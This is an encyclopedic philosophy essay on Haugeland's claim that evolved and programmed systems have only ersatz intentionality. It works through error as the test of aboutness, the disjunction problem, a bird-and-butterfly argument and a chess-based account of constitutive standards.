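# Ersatz intentionality: whether evolved and programmed systems are about the world or only imitate it

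## What it means to be about something, and why error is the test

The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) used the term "ersatz intentionality" for behaviour that looks directed at the world in a system with no understanding of what it would be right or wrong about. "Intentionality" here means being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. The philosopher Joseph Rouse reported in 1999 that Haugeland applied the term to animals and computers. Other philosophers reject the label for widely differing reasons, and the dispute depends on a few concepts that have narrower meanings in philosophy than in ordinary speech.

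### Aboutness

In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) contrast a belief about icebergs with an iceberg, which is not about anything. The belief also has a content, which is the way it presents icebergs as being, such as dangerous or mostly under water.

Beliefs are the standard example of things that are about something, but there are others. A street map of Paris is about Paris, and it has content, since it places one station north of the river and another south of it. A thermostat is harder to classify. In a simple model, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a circuit that turns on the furnace. People sometimes joke that the thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. Is the bent strip about the temperature, or is it just bending metal?

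*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, says that the likeness between thermostats and thinking animals is real, but that most people feel it is plain wrong to talk of a thermostat's thoughts and wants. It explains this feeling by arguing that such talk is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A dog may get up when it hears its lead, sees its owner's boots, or hears a certain word, and "it expects a walk" ties these episodes together. A thermostat's episodes are all covered by one short mechanical explanation, so a belief would have nothing left to unify.

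Philosophers call a mental state "intentional" when it is about something, which has little to do with acting on purpose. A fear of spiders is intentional because it is about spiders, though nobody is afraid of them on purpose. An intention to catch a train is one intentional state among many, alongside beliefs, hopes and memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *intentio*, which derives from a verb for being directed towards some goal or thing. Medieval scholastics coined the term, and Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century. He claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and no physical phenomena do, and concluded that the mental could not be a species of the physical. That conclusion is far from generally accepted, but it left later philosophers with the problem of how a physical thing such as a brain could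 be about anything.

Two oddities of aboutness make it hard to explain in the obvious way, as a physical connection (most likely cause and effect) between a state and its object. First, a state can be about something that doesn't exist. People have believed in Poseidon, who never caused anything. It doesn't help to say that their beliefs were about the *idea* of Poseidon because, as Dennett and Haugeland point out, everyone can agree that the idea exists without believing in the god. Second, it matters how the object is picked out. In their example, a man hopes that his sister will marry Jones. Jones is in fact the Mad Strangler, but it doesn't follow that the man hopes she will marry the Mad Strangler. Cause and effect can't explain this difference, since whatever Jones causes, the Strangler causes too.

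### Original and derived intentionality

A row of ink marks can be about Napoleon because the marks belong to a language that people with beliefs about Napoleon use to communicate. This sort of intentionality is derived, meaning that it comes from something that already has aboutness. A word gets its meaning from speakers, and a map from the people who draw and read it. Original intentionality does not come from anything else in this way.

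It seems at first that not all intentionality can be derived. If every state had to get its aboutness from some other state, there would be no source for any of it. For a long time most philosophers assumed, without much discussion, that minds were the source. In a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland said he had introduced the terms "original" and "derived" intentionality so that philosophers could state this assumption, ask whether it was defensible and, above all, look into alternatives. So the distinction does not itself imply that only minds have original intentionality.

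Artefacts make the traditional answer look so obvious that it is easy to forget the question is open. In the later pages of Dennett and Haugeland, which he wrote alone, Dennett describes an encyclopedia loaded into a computer with a system for answering typed questions. A naive user might imagine a person at the other end. Anyone who knows how it works will regard it as a tool, whose answers are about the world only because people use them to find out about the world. A chess computer even has a goal, to beat its opponent, and some of its internal states stand for positions on the board. But people gave it the goal, and it can seem that they gave the states their meaning too.

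Dennett calls this line of thought persuasive but adds that it is not really an argument, which seems right. The two examples show that a machine's states can get their meaning from users. They don't show whether those states could also have meaning in some other way.

### Why error is the test

People need a criterion if they are not to decide by intuition which things have original intentionality. In the Haugeland and Pagondiotis interview, Haugeland proposes replacing the question of how anything can be about anything with the question of how there can be a difference between being right and being wrong about things, where the difference depends on the things themselves. He holds that the two questions are ultimately the same, because if intentional states could not fail, it would be empty to say that any of them succeeded.

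An example from the same interview helps, though Haugeland uses it to make a point about rules. One could say that the moon follows a rule to orbit the earth along a certain path at a certain speed. In that sense every physical object follows rules, and the observation is of no interest. If the moon strayed from its predicted path, astronomers would correct their description of the orbit rather than accuse the moon of a mistake. Nothing the moon could do would count as getting the rule wrong, so nothing it does counts as getting it right, and saying that it follows a rule adds nothing to a description of how it moves.

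The same goes for states that merely vary with something in the world. A tree adds a ring in most years, so a forester can estimate its age by counting its rings. If a bad drought leaves no ring, the count will be a year short. The forester has then made an error, but it would be strange to say that the tree has. The rings themselves would be about the tree's age only if some standard made them right or wrong about it, rather than just useful or useless to a forester.

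Haugeland's clause about the things themselves also matters, because a belief can be about icebergs only if the icebergs themselves can make it false. If whatever seemed right to a creature was right, the creature might have a word for success, but the world would not affect when the word applied.

Philosophers who disagree about animals agree on this much. Susan Hurley, for instance, accepts that an animal has reasons of its own only if it can make mistakes, but she holds in *Making sense of animals* that nonhuman animals can meet this requirement even though they lack full conceptual abilities. So the test does not by itself rule out animals or machines. The result depends on what counts as a mistake, and it helps to distinguish several things that people loosely call "going wrong".

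If a thermostat's contacts fuse, the furnace keeps running while the room gets hotter. The thermostat has malfunctioned because it no longer works as its makers designed it to. To call it broken, we need to know what it was for, but we don't need to suppose that it has any view about the temperature. A heart can malfunction in this sense even though it is not about anything.

Dennett uses the example of the coin detector in an American vending machine, which should accept quarters and reject everything else. A customer puts in a slug, a worthless disc of the right size and weight, and the machine accepts it. Every part works as the engineers intended, because no detector is foolproof and it would not pay to build one that caught every rare counterfeit. If the detector's state means "quarter", the state is wrong even though nothing has broken. Such misrepresentation without malfunction is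 common in human perception, as when a healthy eye sees a straight stick as bent because half of it is under water.

The last kind of failure involves no error. A commuter knows that her train leaves at six and sets out in good time, but a tyre bursts on the way to the station and she misses it. Her belief was correct; the action failed through bad luck. Good luck can also make an action succeed despite a false belief. A man who wrongly thinks the same train leaves at half past six will catch it if it runs thirty minutes late.

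These cases matter because success in action and function are easier to find in nature than correctness, and some theories try to explain correctness in terms of them. The commuters show that a true belief can lead to failure and a false one to success. Hearts and eyes plainly have functions, but a failure to perform a function is in the first instance a malfunction, and the coin detector was wrong while it was functioning perfectly. A theory that derives truth and falsehood from success or function has to account for these differences. Much of the disagreement between Haugeland and his opponents is about whether any theory has done so.

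### The disjunction problem

A walker looking across a valley at dusk mistakes a cow for a deer. We would naturally say that the walker's resulting state, D, means "deer" and is wrong on this occasion.

One explanation of why D means "deer" is that a state means whatever reliably causes it, but this leaves no room for error. Deer reliably cause D, but so do distant cows in poor light. D would therefore mean "deer or distant cow", and it would be correct when the animal across the valley is a distant cow. The same reasoning applies to anything else that reliably causes D, so D could never be wrong about any of its reliable causes. If Haugeland's test is sound, D would then not be about anything. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a claim made with "or".

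Counting only the most frequent cause does not save the proposal. In dairy country, cows may put the walker into D more often than deer do, and it would be odd if D came to mean "cow" just because the walker had moved there. A better idea is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, close up and in daylight. This gives the right answer, but we still have to explain what makes those conditions good. We can't define them as the conditions in which D is correct, because we were trying to explain what makes D correct. The walker could go closer and say "oh, a cow", but that doesn't settle the matter either, because we would still have to explain why this later state means "cow" and not "cow, or deer seen from an odd angle".

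The problem has an easy solution for the coin detector. Slugs of the right make put the device into its accepting state by the same laws of physics as quarters do, so its mechanism alone would equally justify calling it a slug detector or a quarter-or-slug detector. Dennett says it is a quarter detector because the people who design, build, own and use it share the intention that it detect quarters. He gives a real example. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as U.S. quarters, and standard vending machines cannot distinguish the two coins. If the detector is moved to Panama and used by an owner who wants balboas, a U.S. quarter becomes a kind of slug. The machine accepts the same coins as before, but different ones now count as mistakes.

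So the detector's standard of correctness comes from its owners. Humans and wolves that watch deer have no owners. If their states can be wrong about deer, the standard has to come from somewhere else.

### What "ersatz" adds

Ersatz intentionality is different from derived intentionality. Derived meaning is real meaning. A map of Paris is about Paris, and if it puts a station on the wrong bank of the river, it is wrong, even though its standard of correctness comes from someone else. *Ersatz* is the German word for a substitute, and in English it usually means an inferior one, like the roasted chicory people drink when they cannot get coffee. An ersatz intentional state has not borrowed its aboutness from anyone. Observers find it convenient to describe the system as if its states were about things, and the description works, but in Haugeland's view there is nothing for the states to be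 right or wrong about from the system's own side.

A single machine can plausibly supply examples of both derived and ersatz intentionality. The sentences that the automated encyclopedia prints have derived meaning because people wrote them and read them. If a visitor says that the machine *believes* what it prints, the belief attributed to the machine would be ersatz.

The temptation to talk this way is strong, even about creatures far simpler than the clever animals. The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* remarks that when a microscopic creature meets an obstacle and sets off on another course, nothing seems more natural than to suppose that it has represented the world and made a decision. Haugeland thought such talk had a point. His *Understanding*, an essay on Dennett and the philosopher John Searle, set out to agree with both of them on their most central insights about intentionality,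 at the expense of a few others. The idea of imitation suits that aim fairly well, since it lets us grant that belief-talk about an animal or a program succeeds and still hold that something is missing.

For Haugeland, the missing element has to do with caring whether one gets things right. In an early essay on language, he had written more bluntly that the trouble with artificial intelligence is "that computers don't give a damn". *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) applies that essay to present-day language models.

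Haugeland held that genuine intentionality, in which the object itself determines whether the system is right or wrong, requires an ability to take responsibility. He argued from an example about butterflies that selection and programming yield only an imitation of it. Defenders of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by what selection favoured a mechanism for doing, reply that evolutionary history supplies a real standard. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) accordingly ties content to structures that persist for a reason that gives them a function. Dennett denies that there is any fact about what a state means beyond what successful interpretation delivers, whether in people or in vending machines. Searle insists that there is such a fact in people. Other philosophers think that aboutness comes in kinds or degrees, so that a wolf might have genuine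 aboutness but much less of it than a person.

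## Haugeland's argument that selection and programming yield only an imitation

Haugeland made his main case against biological accounts of aboutness in "Truth and Rule-Following", the last essay in his 1998 collection *Having Thought*. In it, he examines what makes it possible to tell the truth. A wolf's state can be wrong about a deer only if some standard makes it wrong, and a standard is a kind of rule. So Haugeland asks what kinds of rules there are, and whether the kind that biology supplies could make anything true or false. The numbered premises below reconstruct his argument.

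1. A state has aboutness of its own only if it can be wrong about something, and wrong whatever an observer chooses to say about it.
2. A state is wrong only if it breaks a rule that governs it. Departing from a rule that merely describes it is not enough.
3. Nobody can follow every governing rule by following another rule of the same sort. The rules that make thoughts and statements true or false must therefore rest on rules of some other sort.
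4. In an animal, the only candidates are biological rules, which come from what selection favoured its organs and mechanisms for doing.
5. Biological rules distinguish a mechanism that works properly from one that malfunctions, and they distinguish nothing further.
6. Being wrong is something further, because a mechanism can work properly in good conditions and still deliver a falsehood.

If all six premises are true, nothing makes an animal's states wrong about anything, and they have no aboutness of their own. Premise 1 is the error test, with a clause about observers that not everyone accepts. The other premises need some explanation, especially premise 5, which the bird example is meant to support.

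### Rules that describe and rules that govern

Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, explains the distinction in premise 2 with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up identical. If the shopper picks up margarine when his list has "butter" on it, he can't correct his mistake by changing the word to "margarine". But if the detective writes "butter" when the shopper picks up margarine, the detective should correct his mistake that way.

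Haugeland calls a rule factual if, like the detective's list, it describes what happens and needs correcting when it doesn't fit. The moon's "rule" for orbiting the earth is factual. A governing rule works like the shopper's list, so a misfit is normally a fault in the behaviour. Biology appears to supply many governing rules. If a patient's heart stops, the doctor concludes that the heart has failed, not that the textbooks were wrong to say that hearts pump blood. Haugeland can accept all of this, but he asks what such rules can make a heart, or a brain, wrong *about*.

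Premise 3 comes from Wittgenstein. Suppose a collector tells an assistant to set aside the yellow butterflies. If the assistant is unsure what counts as yellow, she can consult a colour chart, but then she has to know how to compare a wing with the chart. The collector might tell her to compare them in daylight with the chart held flat. If she needed a further rule for applying that instruction, another for applying that rule, and so on, she would never set aside any butterflies. At some point she just has to see that the wing matches.

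Haugeland calls this compliance "basic", meaning that it doesn't come about by complying with other rules *of the same sort*, though it may rest on rules of a different sort. The rules for using the word "yellow" are rules about meaning, so explaining them by biological functions would avoid the circularity of explaining them by more rules about meaning. A bird's colour vision works as it should without the bird consulting anything, so function looks like a good place for the explanation to stop. This gives philosophers who hope to explain meaning in the terms of natural science a sensible reason to appeal to function.

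Haugeland separately rejects social rules, the other obvious foundation. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical discussion of his book, quotes his reason, which is that everyone in a community can be consistently wrong about something.

### The bird and the butterflies

Haugeland imagines a species of insect-eating bird that evolved where most yellow butterflies were poisonous and most others were not. The species developed a mechanism that detects yellow butterflies and makes the bird avoid them. A healthy bird, in plenty of light, comes across one of the rare harmless yellow butterflies. The detector fires, and the bird leaves the butterfly alone.

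In the passage that Toribio quotes, Haugeland considers a bird that rejects a harmless butterfly and finds "no grounds for suggesting that it mistook that butterfly for a poisonous one". Likewise, in his view, a bird that accepts a rare poisonous butterfly that is orange has not mistaken it for a harmless one. He concludes that the bird's response can mean only "whatever actually elicits it in normal birds in normal conditions".

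Suppose that a few harmless butterflies have a striped pattern that happens to set off the detector, so that every healthy bird avoids them too. If the response means whatever elicits it in normal birds, then the striped butterflies are among the things it means, and the birds are not mistaking stripes for yellow. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to compromise by giving up the claim that the detector is about poison and keeping the more modest claim that it is about colour.

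Haugeland's formula allows for some failures. A bird with a damaged eye may avoid orange butterflies, and a healthy bird may avoid them at sunset, when the light makes them look yellow. Normal birds don't respond in either way under normal conditions, so a biologist can fault the eye in the first case and the light in the second. But the formula doesn't allow a healthy bird in good light to be wrong about a butterfly.

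### Counting the errors

Suppose that a healthy bird inspects 1,000 butterflies in good light. The detector fires at all 505 yellow and striped ones and does not fire at the other 495. Whether the bird has made any errors depends on what the firing means.

| Butterflies (invented numbers) | Number | Detector | If firing means "poisonous" | If firing means "yellow" | If firing means "whatever sets it off in normal birds" |
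|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, poisonous | 480 | fires | right | right | right |
| Yellow, harmless | 20 | fires | false alarm | right | right |
| Orange, poisonous | 10 | silent | miss | right | right |
| Orange, harmless | 485 | silent | right | right | right |
| Striped, harmless | 5 | fires | false alarm | false alarm | right |
| **Total errors** | | | **35** (25 false alarms, 10 misses) | **5** (false alarms) | **0** |

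The bird does exactly the same thing in all three columns. Studying its brain more closely would not help us choose between them, because in each column we already assume that we know what makes the detector fire.

We also can't settle the meaning by choosing the one that makes the bird right most often. The bird is right 96.5 per cent of the time if firing means "poisonous", 99.5 per cent if it means "yellow", and 100 per cent if it means whatever sets the detector off. A meaning that includes every normal cause will always score highest, but by the error test it is hardly a meaning at all. This is the disjunction problem again, but appealing to normal conditions no longer helps. The walker who mistook a cow for a deer was looking across a valley at dusk, whereas the bird makes its mistakes even when it is healthy and the light is good.

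If firing means "yellow", every healthy bird misrepresents every striped butterfly in the same way. Angela Mendelovici argued that theories that explain a state's content by what the state tracks, including teleosemantics, cannot account for such reliable misrepresentation. Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that teleosemantics can accommodate most of these cases and that its failure to accommodate the rest is no objection to it.

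### Why biology seems to favour the reading without errors

Haugeland denies that the detector's firing means "poisonous", even though the detector was useful because it helped birds avoid poison. He argues that biology gives no basis for regarding a system as "functioning properly, but nevertheless misinforming". Biologists can say what a mechanism does when it works properly and why mechanisms of that kind spread. But the detector that spread in this species fires at every yellow butterfly, including harmless ones, and the birds' ancestors avoided those too. A bird that avoids a harmless yellow butterfly today is doing what its ancestors did, and a biologist would find no malfunction in it.

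Adding fitness losses to the example makes his point clearer and shows where it can be challenged. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bird loses 1 unit of fitness by missing a harmless meal and 20 by eating a poisonous butterfly. Over the 1,000 butterflies, a bird with the detector loses 225 units, 25 for missed meals and 200 for eating the ten poisonous orange butterflies. A bird that ate everything would lose 9,800, and one that avoided everything would lose 510. Selection would therefore favour the detector over eating everything or avoiding everything. This holds whatever we take the firing to mean, because the loss is 225 units in every column of the table.

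An opponent could object, however, that all the harm to the bird comes from the 35 of the 1,000 butterflies that count as errors if firing means "poisonous". That looks like a good biological reason to prefer "poisonous", and it is close to the reason that defenders of teleosemantics give. Haugeland has to accept that the 35 cases are failures, since the bird went hungry or fell ill, and reply that a failure is not by itself an error about the butterfly, just as the commuter who missed her train because of a burst tyre failed but was right about the train.

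People, at least, can be wrong when nothing in them has malfunctioned, as when someone with healthy eyes sees a half-submerged stick as bent. This is good evidence for premise 6 as a claim about people, but it doesn't show that the bird can't misrepresent things. That depends on premise 5, and therefore on whether biology provides any standard beyond working properly.

Others agree with Haugeland that it hasn't. Mann and Pain (2021) disagree with him, but in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* they list his contrast between functioning properly and getting things right alongside similar contrasts in Hubert Dreyfus, Tyler Burge and several others. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, their main opponents, argue that selection may give a state the function of guiding an animal's responses to certain things without giving it the function of representing how those things are. On this view,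 the bird's detector has the function of turning the bird away from yellow butterflies, which it may do well or badly, but it doesn't have the function of representing a butterfly as poisonous. Hutto and Myin trace real content to social practices, which Haugeland thinks can't be enough either.

This is a reasonable description of the detector, but we don't yet have a reason to prefer it. In a bird this simple, turning away from a butterfly would look the same from outside as classing it as poisonous. The butterfly example makes it plausible that biology doesn't determine the meaning. To prove this, Haugeland would have to show that no fact about the bird's history could determine it, and the uneven losses suggest that such a fact might.

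### From selection to programming

What counts as an error by a programmed system depends on what people use it for, even though, unlike the bird, it has designers who can decide what its states mean. If a machine with a camera and a sorting arm fired at the same 505 butterflies as the bird, it would make 35 errors for a zoo removing poisonous butterflies, 5 for a dealer collecting yellow ones, and none for a technician checking only whether the camera responds as specified.

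Each count now has a justification, but the standard belongs to the users, as it did with the coin detector, so the machine's states have derived intentionality at best. If we set the users aside and ask what the machine itself could be wrong about, its case is the same as the bird's. The program either runs as written or doesn't, and if it does, it has done nothing wrong by any standard of its own.

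In the Haugeland and Pagondiotis interview, Haugeland considers whether a machine could make a standard its own by comparing computers with people who act on explicit instructions. Both can reliably follow a rule, but people can choose whether to follow it. Haugeland argues that a computer can't refuse to execute whatever program has the highest priority, as long as the code is well formed. Computers sometimes appear to choose, as when a secure operating system prevents another program from running, but he attributes this to the operating system's higher priority.

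He then considers the objection that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience may also just be following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls this idea "absurd, and even vile", and says that taking responsibility means deciding who one is, which is not a matter of following rules. He is "quite confident" that computational machines cannot take responsibility in this sense.

This is the weakest part of his case, because he says he is confident but gives very little argument. The comparison may also be unfair, because it compares a whole person with only the part of a computer that executes instructions. A person's neurons can't refuse to obey the laws of physics either. Haugeland makes much the same complaint about Searle in the same interview. Searle had imagined himself following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols, and pointed out that he could give fluent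 answers without understanding Chinese. Haugeland agrees but says this is irrelevant, since nobody thought the processor would understand Chinese, only that the whole system might. By the same reasoning, a processor's inability to refuse doesn't show that the whole system is unable to refuse.

Haugeland wouldn't credit a program with original intentionality unless it could take responsibility, however well it performed. As his dispute with Searle shows, he doesn't think that programs lack understanding simply because they manipulate symbols. He did think that early programs performed badly, and one of his examples is the sentence "The box was in the pen". To translate it, a program must work out that a box is too big for a fountain pen, so "pen" must mean a child's playpen. Early artificial intelligence never found a good way to pick out the relevant fact from everything a program had stored.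 Haugeland regards this as an empirical failure and says he doesn't know whether any argument shows the problem to be unsolvable in principle.

Haugeland grants that programmed systems and animals can behave in a goal-directed way, guided by information about their surroundings. A chess program pursues a win, takes account of where the pieces are, and changes its plan when its opponent does something unexpected. We can usefully say that it wants to save its queen and believes that a bishop is threatening her. Dennett calls this way of describing a system the intentional stance. We assume the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires.

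Haugeland denies that success of this kind amounts to understanding. Part of his reason is his account of what observers do when they adopt a stance. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes him as holding that a stance is more than a perspective, because those who adopt it insist that things meet a standard. People who attribute beliefs insist on rationality. When a supposed belief doesn't fit, they first try to explain the misfit away, and if they can't, they stop attributing beliefs.

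In the case of the chess program, the observer does all of this insisting. If the program leaves its queen undefended, the observer may look for a hidden plan and, finding none, give up and conclude that the program has a bug. Only the observer had undertaken to make sense of the moves as rational. Dennett's "beliefs" and "desires" may therefore describe a real pattern in the program's behaviour, but Haugeland thinks they fall short of ours because the program does not hold itself to the standard that would make them beliefs.

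### Failing without having anything to answer for

Haugeland objects that birds and programs are answerable only for whether their behaviour succeeds. They lack accountability, which here means being answerable for getting an object right as well. They can still fail, since a bird that eats a poisonous butterfly may die of it. Haugeland accepts in the interview that skills succeed or fail in the world, and says that it would otherwise make no sense to talk of improving them.

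A fair test of this is to look at cases where success and correctness differ, and ask which of them the system responds to. Suppose a bird rejects a harmless yellow butterfly but, because food is plentiful, finds a beetle a moment later. The rejection does the bird no harm and will not change it in any way. A naturalist who labelled the same butterfly "poisonous" might also come to no harm, but her label would still be wrong, and she would have a reason to correct it once she found out.

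Now suppose the bird eats a harmless orange butterfly and then falls ill from an unrelated infection. If birds of this species learn from illness, it may avoid orange butterflies from then on. It would have learned the same lesson if the butterfly had been poisonous. The naturalist could ask whether the butterfly caused the illness.

So an ability to learn does not by itself answer the complaint. The complaint also applies to a program that adjusts itself to raise a score. If its operators mistakenly award points for calling harmless butterflies poisonous, the program will come to call them poisonous, and it will have improved by the only measure it responds to.

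According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, Haugeland also holds that no two acts of recognition are incompatible in themselves, which helps to explain what evolved and programmed systems lack. A bird that avoids a butterfly in the morning and eats the same one in the afternoon has not contradicted itself. The two responses conflict only for someone who holds that a butterfly that is poisonous in the morning is still poisonous in the afternoon. Without some such conviction, the second response gives no reason to think that the first was mistaken.

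Toribio borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor to show the difference between success and correctness. Two people have quarrelled, and one of them restores good relations by saying "I'm sorry". A loud explosion might have worked equally well, by alarming the other person so much that she forgot the quarrel and was glad of the company. Either would have been the right move in the sense that it worked, but only the apology would have worked because of what it meant. If the most we can say for the bird's response is that it usually works, we have not yet given a reason to class it with the apology.

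The objection is strong against any theory that identifies being right with doing well. But opponents can apply the same test to people. The naturalist corrects her label only because evidence reaches her, and if all her evidence were misleading, she would be as badly off as the bird with the infection. Perhaps she just has more sources of information than the bird and is better at comparing them. That would be a difference of degree, which a clever animal or a well-equipped program might narrow. Haugeland needs to name something that more information and better comparison would not provide, and he proposes commitment, a refusal to leave conflicts among one's findings unresolved.

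### Where the rival positions disagree

Defenders of teleosemantics reject premise 5, the claim that biology supports only the distinction between proper working and malfunction. Mann and Pain hold that the function of the mechanism that receives a signal determines what the signal ought to correspond to, so a detector can work properly and still produce a signal that fails to correspond to anything. If the part of the bird that steers it away from butterflies evolved to protect it from poison, the detector was wrong about 35 butterflies.

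Dennett disputes premise 1, specifically the requirement that a state be wrong regardless of what observers say about it. He can agree that nothing inside the bird determines which column of the table is correct. But he thinks nothing inside a person determines such things either, so the bird's aboutness is no more an imitation than ours.

Searle would reject premise 2, that every error breaches a governing rule. In his view, brains produce aboutness through their own causal powers, much as stomachs digest, and a thirsty animal's desire is about water in a way that does not depend on rules. He can therefore agree with Haugeland about computers but disagree about the bird.

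Philosophers who think aboutness comes in kinds or degrees object to different premises. Hurley's view that some animals have reasons of their own fits badly with premise 4, on which an animal has only the standards that selection supplies. Toribio agrees with Haugeland that biological theories leave something out, but she rejects premise 5. She thinks the healthy bird does misrepresent the harmless butterfly, but that no one could hold it responsible for doing so.

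## What Haugeland thinks genuine intentionality requires

Haugeland concluded from his bird example that biology can't make a state right or wrong about anything, but he once defended the view that other people can. Nobody corrects a bird that avoids a harmless butterfly, but people will correct a child who points at a cow and says "deer". In "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), which assigns theories of intentionality to the positions on a baseball field, he favoured the idea that standards arise in communities whose members imitate one another and correct anyone who deviates. By the time he wrote "Truth and Rule-Following", he had decided that imitation and correction were not enough.

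### Why agreement is not enough

Haugeland calls greetings and dance steps "instituted" phenomena. If everyone took such things some other way, he says, "then that's what they would be" (quoted in Henry Jackman's critique, *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*). In a village where people greet each other by touching elbows, for example, a visitor who holds out a hand gets the greeting wrong, but the villagers can't all be wrong about it, because if they all started shaking hands, that would be the greeting.

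Agreement does not settle what is true of water. From antiquity until the 1780s, educated Europeans generally took water to be an element, and a teacher would have corrected a pupil who said that it consisted of two gases. Those who held this view were wrong. If their agreement had made them right, water would have become a compound when the chemists changed their minds. Haugeland therefore requires that people be able to apply a word exactly as their community expects and still be wrong about the object.

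The social account allows for more errors than the biological one. A villager who says "deer" while standing next to a cow is using the word differently from her neighbours, and they can tell her so. But if everyone in the village says "deer" when they see a distant cow at dusk, none of them is mistaken by the village's standard. The biological account has the same problem with the bird, whose response can't count as a mistake because normal birds respond the same way.

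A defender of the social account could appeal to what the village would agree on after investigating. This is more plausible, but only because investigation tends to correct mistakes. The defender then has to explain why the later opinion is a correction and not just a change of custom, like switching from touching elbows to shaking hands. Haugeland tries to explain this with his own theory, which begins with games.

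### What makes a bishop a bishop

Games are useful for studying objectivity, even though people make them up, because it is unusually clear what makes something in a game the object that it is. A piece of carved wood is a bishop only because of its role in chess, and a bottle cap works just as well if both players treat it as a bishop. A constitutive standard is one that determines what can count as an object of a given kind.

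Haugeland thinks the phrase "constitutive rules", which philosophers often use, conflates four different things. In chess, the rulebook contains regulations, such as the one that bishops move diagonally, which players can obey or break. The pieces and positions must also meet standards, which include more than the regulations. If the bishops drifted to other squares between moves, there would be no chess on that board, even though no player had broken a rule. Players also need the skill to tell whether the pieces meet the standards, because otherwise the standards would make no difference to their play. Finally, they must be committed to the standards, since someone could notice that a bishop had moved like a knight and not mind.

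Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, cites this account as an interesting alternative to Searle's, which gives constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". Huemer complains that philosophers who take rulebooks as their model put the rules before the practice. People played football, and probably chess, before anyone wrote down the rules, and someone could learn either game just by watching. Nobody could have created the first language by laying down its rules, because stating them would have required a language.

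Haugeland then distinguishes two sorts of skill. Mundane skills are abilities to recognise and deal with the things in a domain, such as telling a bishop from a pawn or seeing that a king is in check. Constitutive skills are abilities to tell whether what we have recognised accords with the standards. Each sort depends on the other. We can't see that a bishop has moved illegally without recognising it as a bishop, and without standards that make them bishops there would be none to recognise.

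Suppose a player sees one of her opponent's bishops on a light square and, ten moves later, sees what she takes to be the same bishop on a dark square. Neither observation is suspicious by itself. But a bishop that moves only diagonally stays on squares of one colour, so something has gone wrong. She may have misread the board or confused the two bishops, or someone may have nudged a piece. She made the two observations with her mundane skills, but she needed a constitutive skill to notice that together they conflict with the rules.

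A bishop that moves to a square of the wrong colour belongs to what Haugeland calls the "excluded zone", which consists of everything that people could recognise if it happened but that the standards rule out. Haugeland calls such things conceivable but not possible. If the players couldn't recognise a bishop on the wrong colour, they would learn nothing from never seeing one. If the standards ruled nothing out, any series of observations would be as acceptable as any other. The zone must also be empty in fact, and the players can't make it empty just by agreeing that it should be.

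Constitutive skills monitor the results of other skills, so someone could accept Haugeland's account of them without sharing his low opinion of animals. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, combines the account with Elisabeth Camp's theory of concepts. Camp takes concepts to be representations that a thinker can recombine systematically and spontaneously, an ability that doesn't require language. Temple argues that Camp's theory can't explain what is distinctive about human rationality and that Haugeland's theory of objectivity can supply the missing explanation.

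### How several findings can show that another is wrong

Jackman illustrates the theory with a distant cow that looks like a deer. Suppose a walker looks at an animal three times as she approaches it, and each time classes it as a deer or a cow. There are eight conceivable series of findings. If deer can't turn into cows or cows into deer, only two of the eight are possible: deer every time, or cow every time. The other six are in the excluded zone. With ten looks, 1,024 series would be conceivable and still only two would be possible.

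The walker's findings are deer, cow, cow. This series is in the excluded zone, so she can't accept all three. If she rejects the deer finding, the two cow findings fit together, but if she keeps it, she has to reject both of them. Haugeland says the other findings "gang up on" the isolated one. He therefore defines a test as a confrontation between at least two exercises of mundane skills and at least one exercise of a constitutive skill.

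The walker must hold that deer don't turn into cows. Otherwise she would just have a record of a deer followed by two cows, with no more reason to revise it than if she had recorded rain followed by sunshine. This gives Haugeland an answer to the disjunction problem. If the walker had meant "deer or distant cow", her findings would not have conflicted, because a distant cow stops being a distant cow when someone walks up to it, and she would have had nothing to take back. She treats them as conflicting because she took herself to be classifying the animal by something that doesn't change as she gets closer.

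She could also keep all three findings by supposing that the deer had run off and a cow had taken its place, but then she would have to give up another mundane finding, that it was the same animal throughout. Under the standard she has to give up something, but she may need to look for hoofprints to decide what.

Counting findings is too crude a way to settle the matter. If the walker had looked ten times from across the valley and once from close up, she would have ten deer findings and one cow finding, but the cow finding would still be right. Haugeland's talk of an "overwhelming majority" is more convincing if it covers everything the walker has found out, including that things often look different from far away or in poor light, that the animal has just mooed, and that the farmer keeps cows in that field. Other standards connect these findings to one another and to the question of what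 the animal is.

This also means the close-up finding needs no special status. If the "cow" turned out to be a painted board, the walker would have to take back that finding too. Her findings can correct one another even if any of them could be wrong.

### From chess to science

Chess still differs from science in that players can easily recognise the pieces, move the pieces themselves, and normally know the rules before they start. Haugeland approaches science by imagining variants of chess without these conveniences. In esoteric chess, recognising the pieces takes special skill. In automatic chess, the pieces move by themselves. In empirical chess, people also have to find out what the game is, and whether there is one at all.

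Suppose some researchers can observe an automatic board only through unreliable instruments. They propose that pieces of a certain kind always stay on squares of the same colour. They thought of this standard themselves, but they can't make the pieces obey it. If they keep finding such pieces on the wrong colour, however carefully they adjust the instruments, they will have to look for a different game. If the standard holds up over thousands of observations that could have gone against it, they have learned something about the board.

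Haugeland calls this kind of success "disclosure" and distinguishes it from ordinary discovery. Finding that a particular rook is indefensible is a discovery within chess, while disclosure is finding that there is a playable game in which rooks can be defended or lost.

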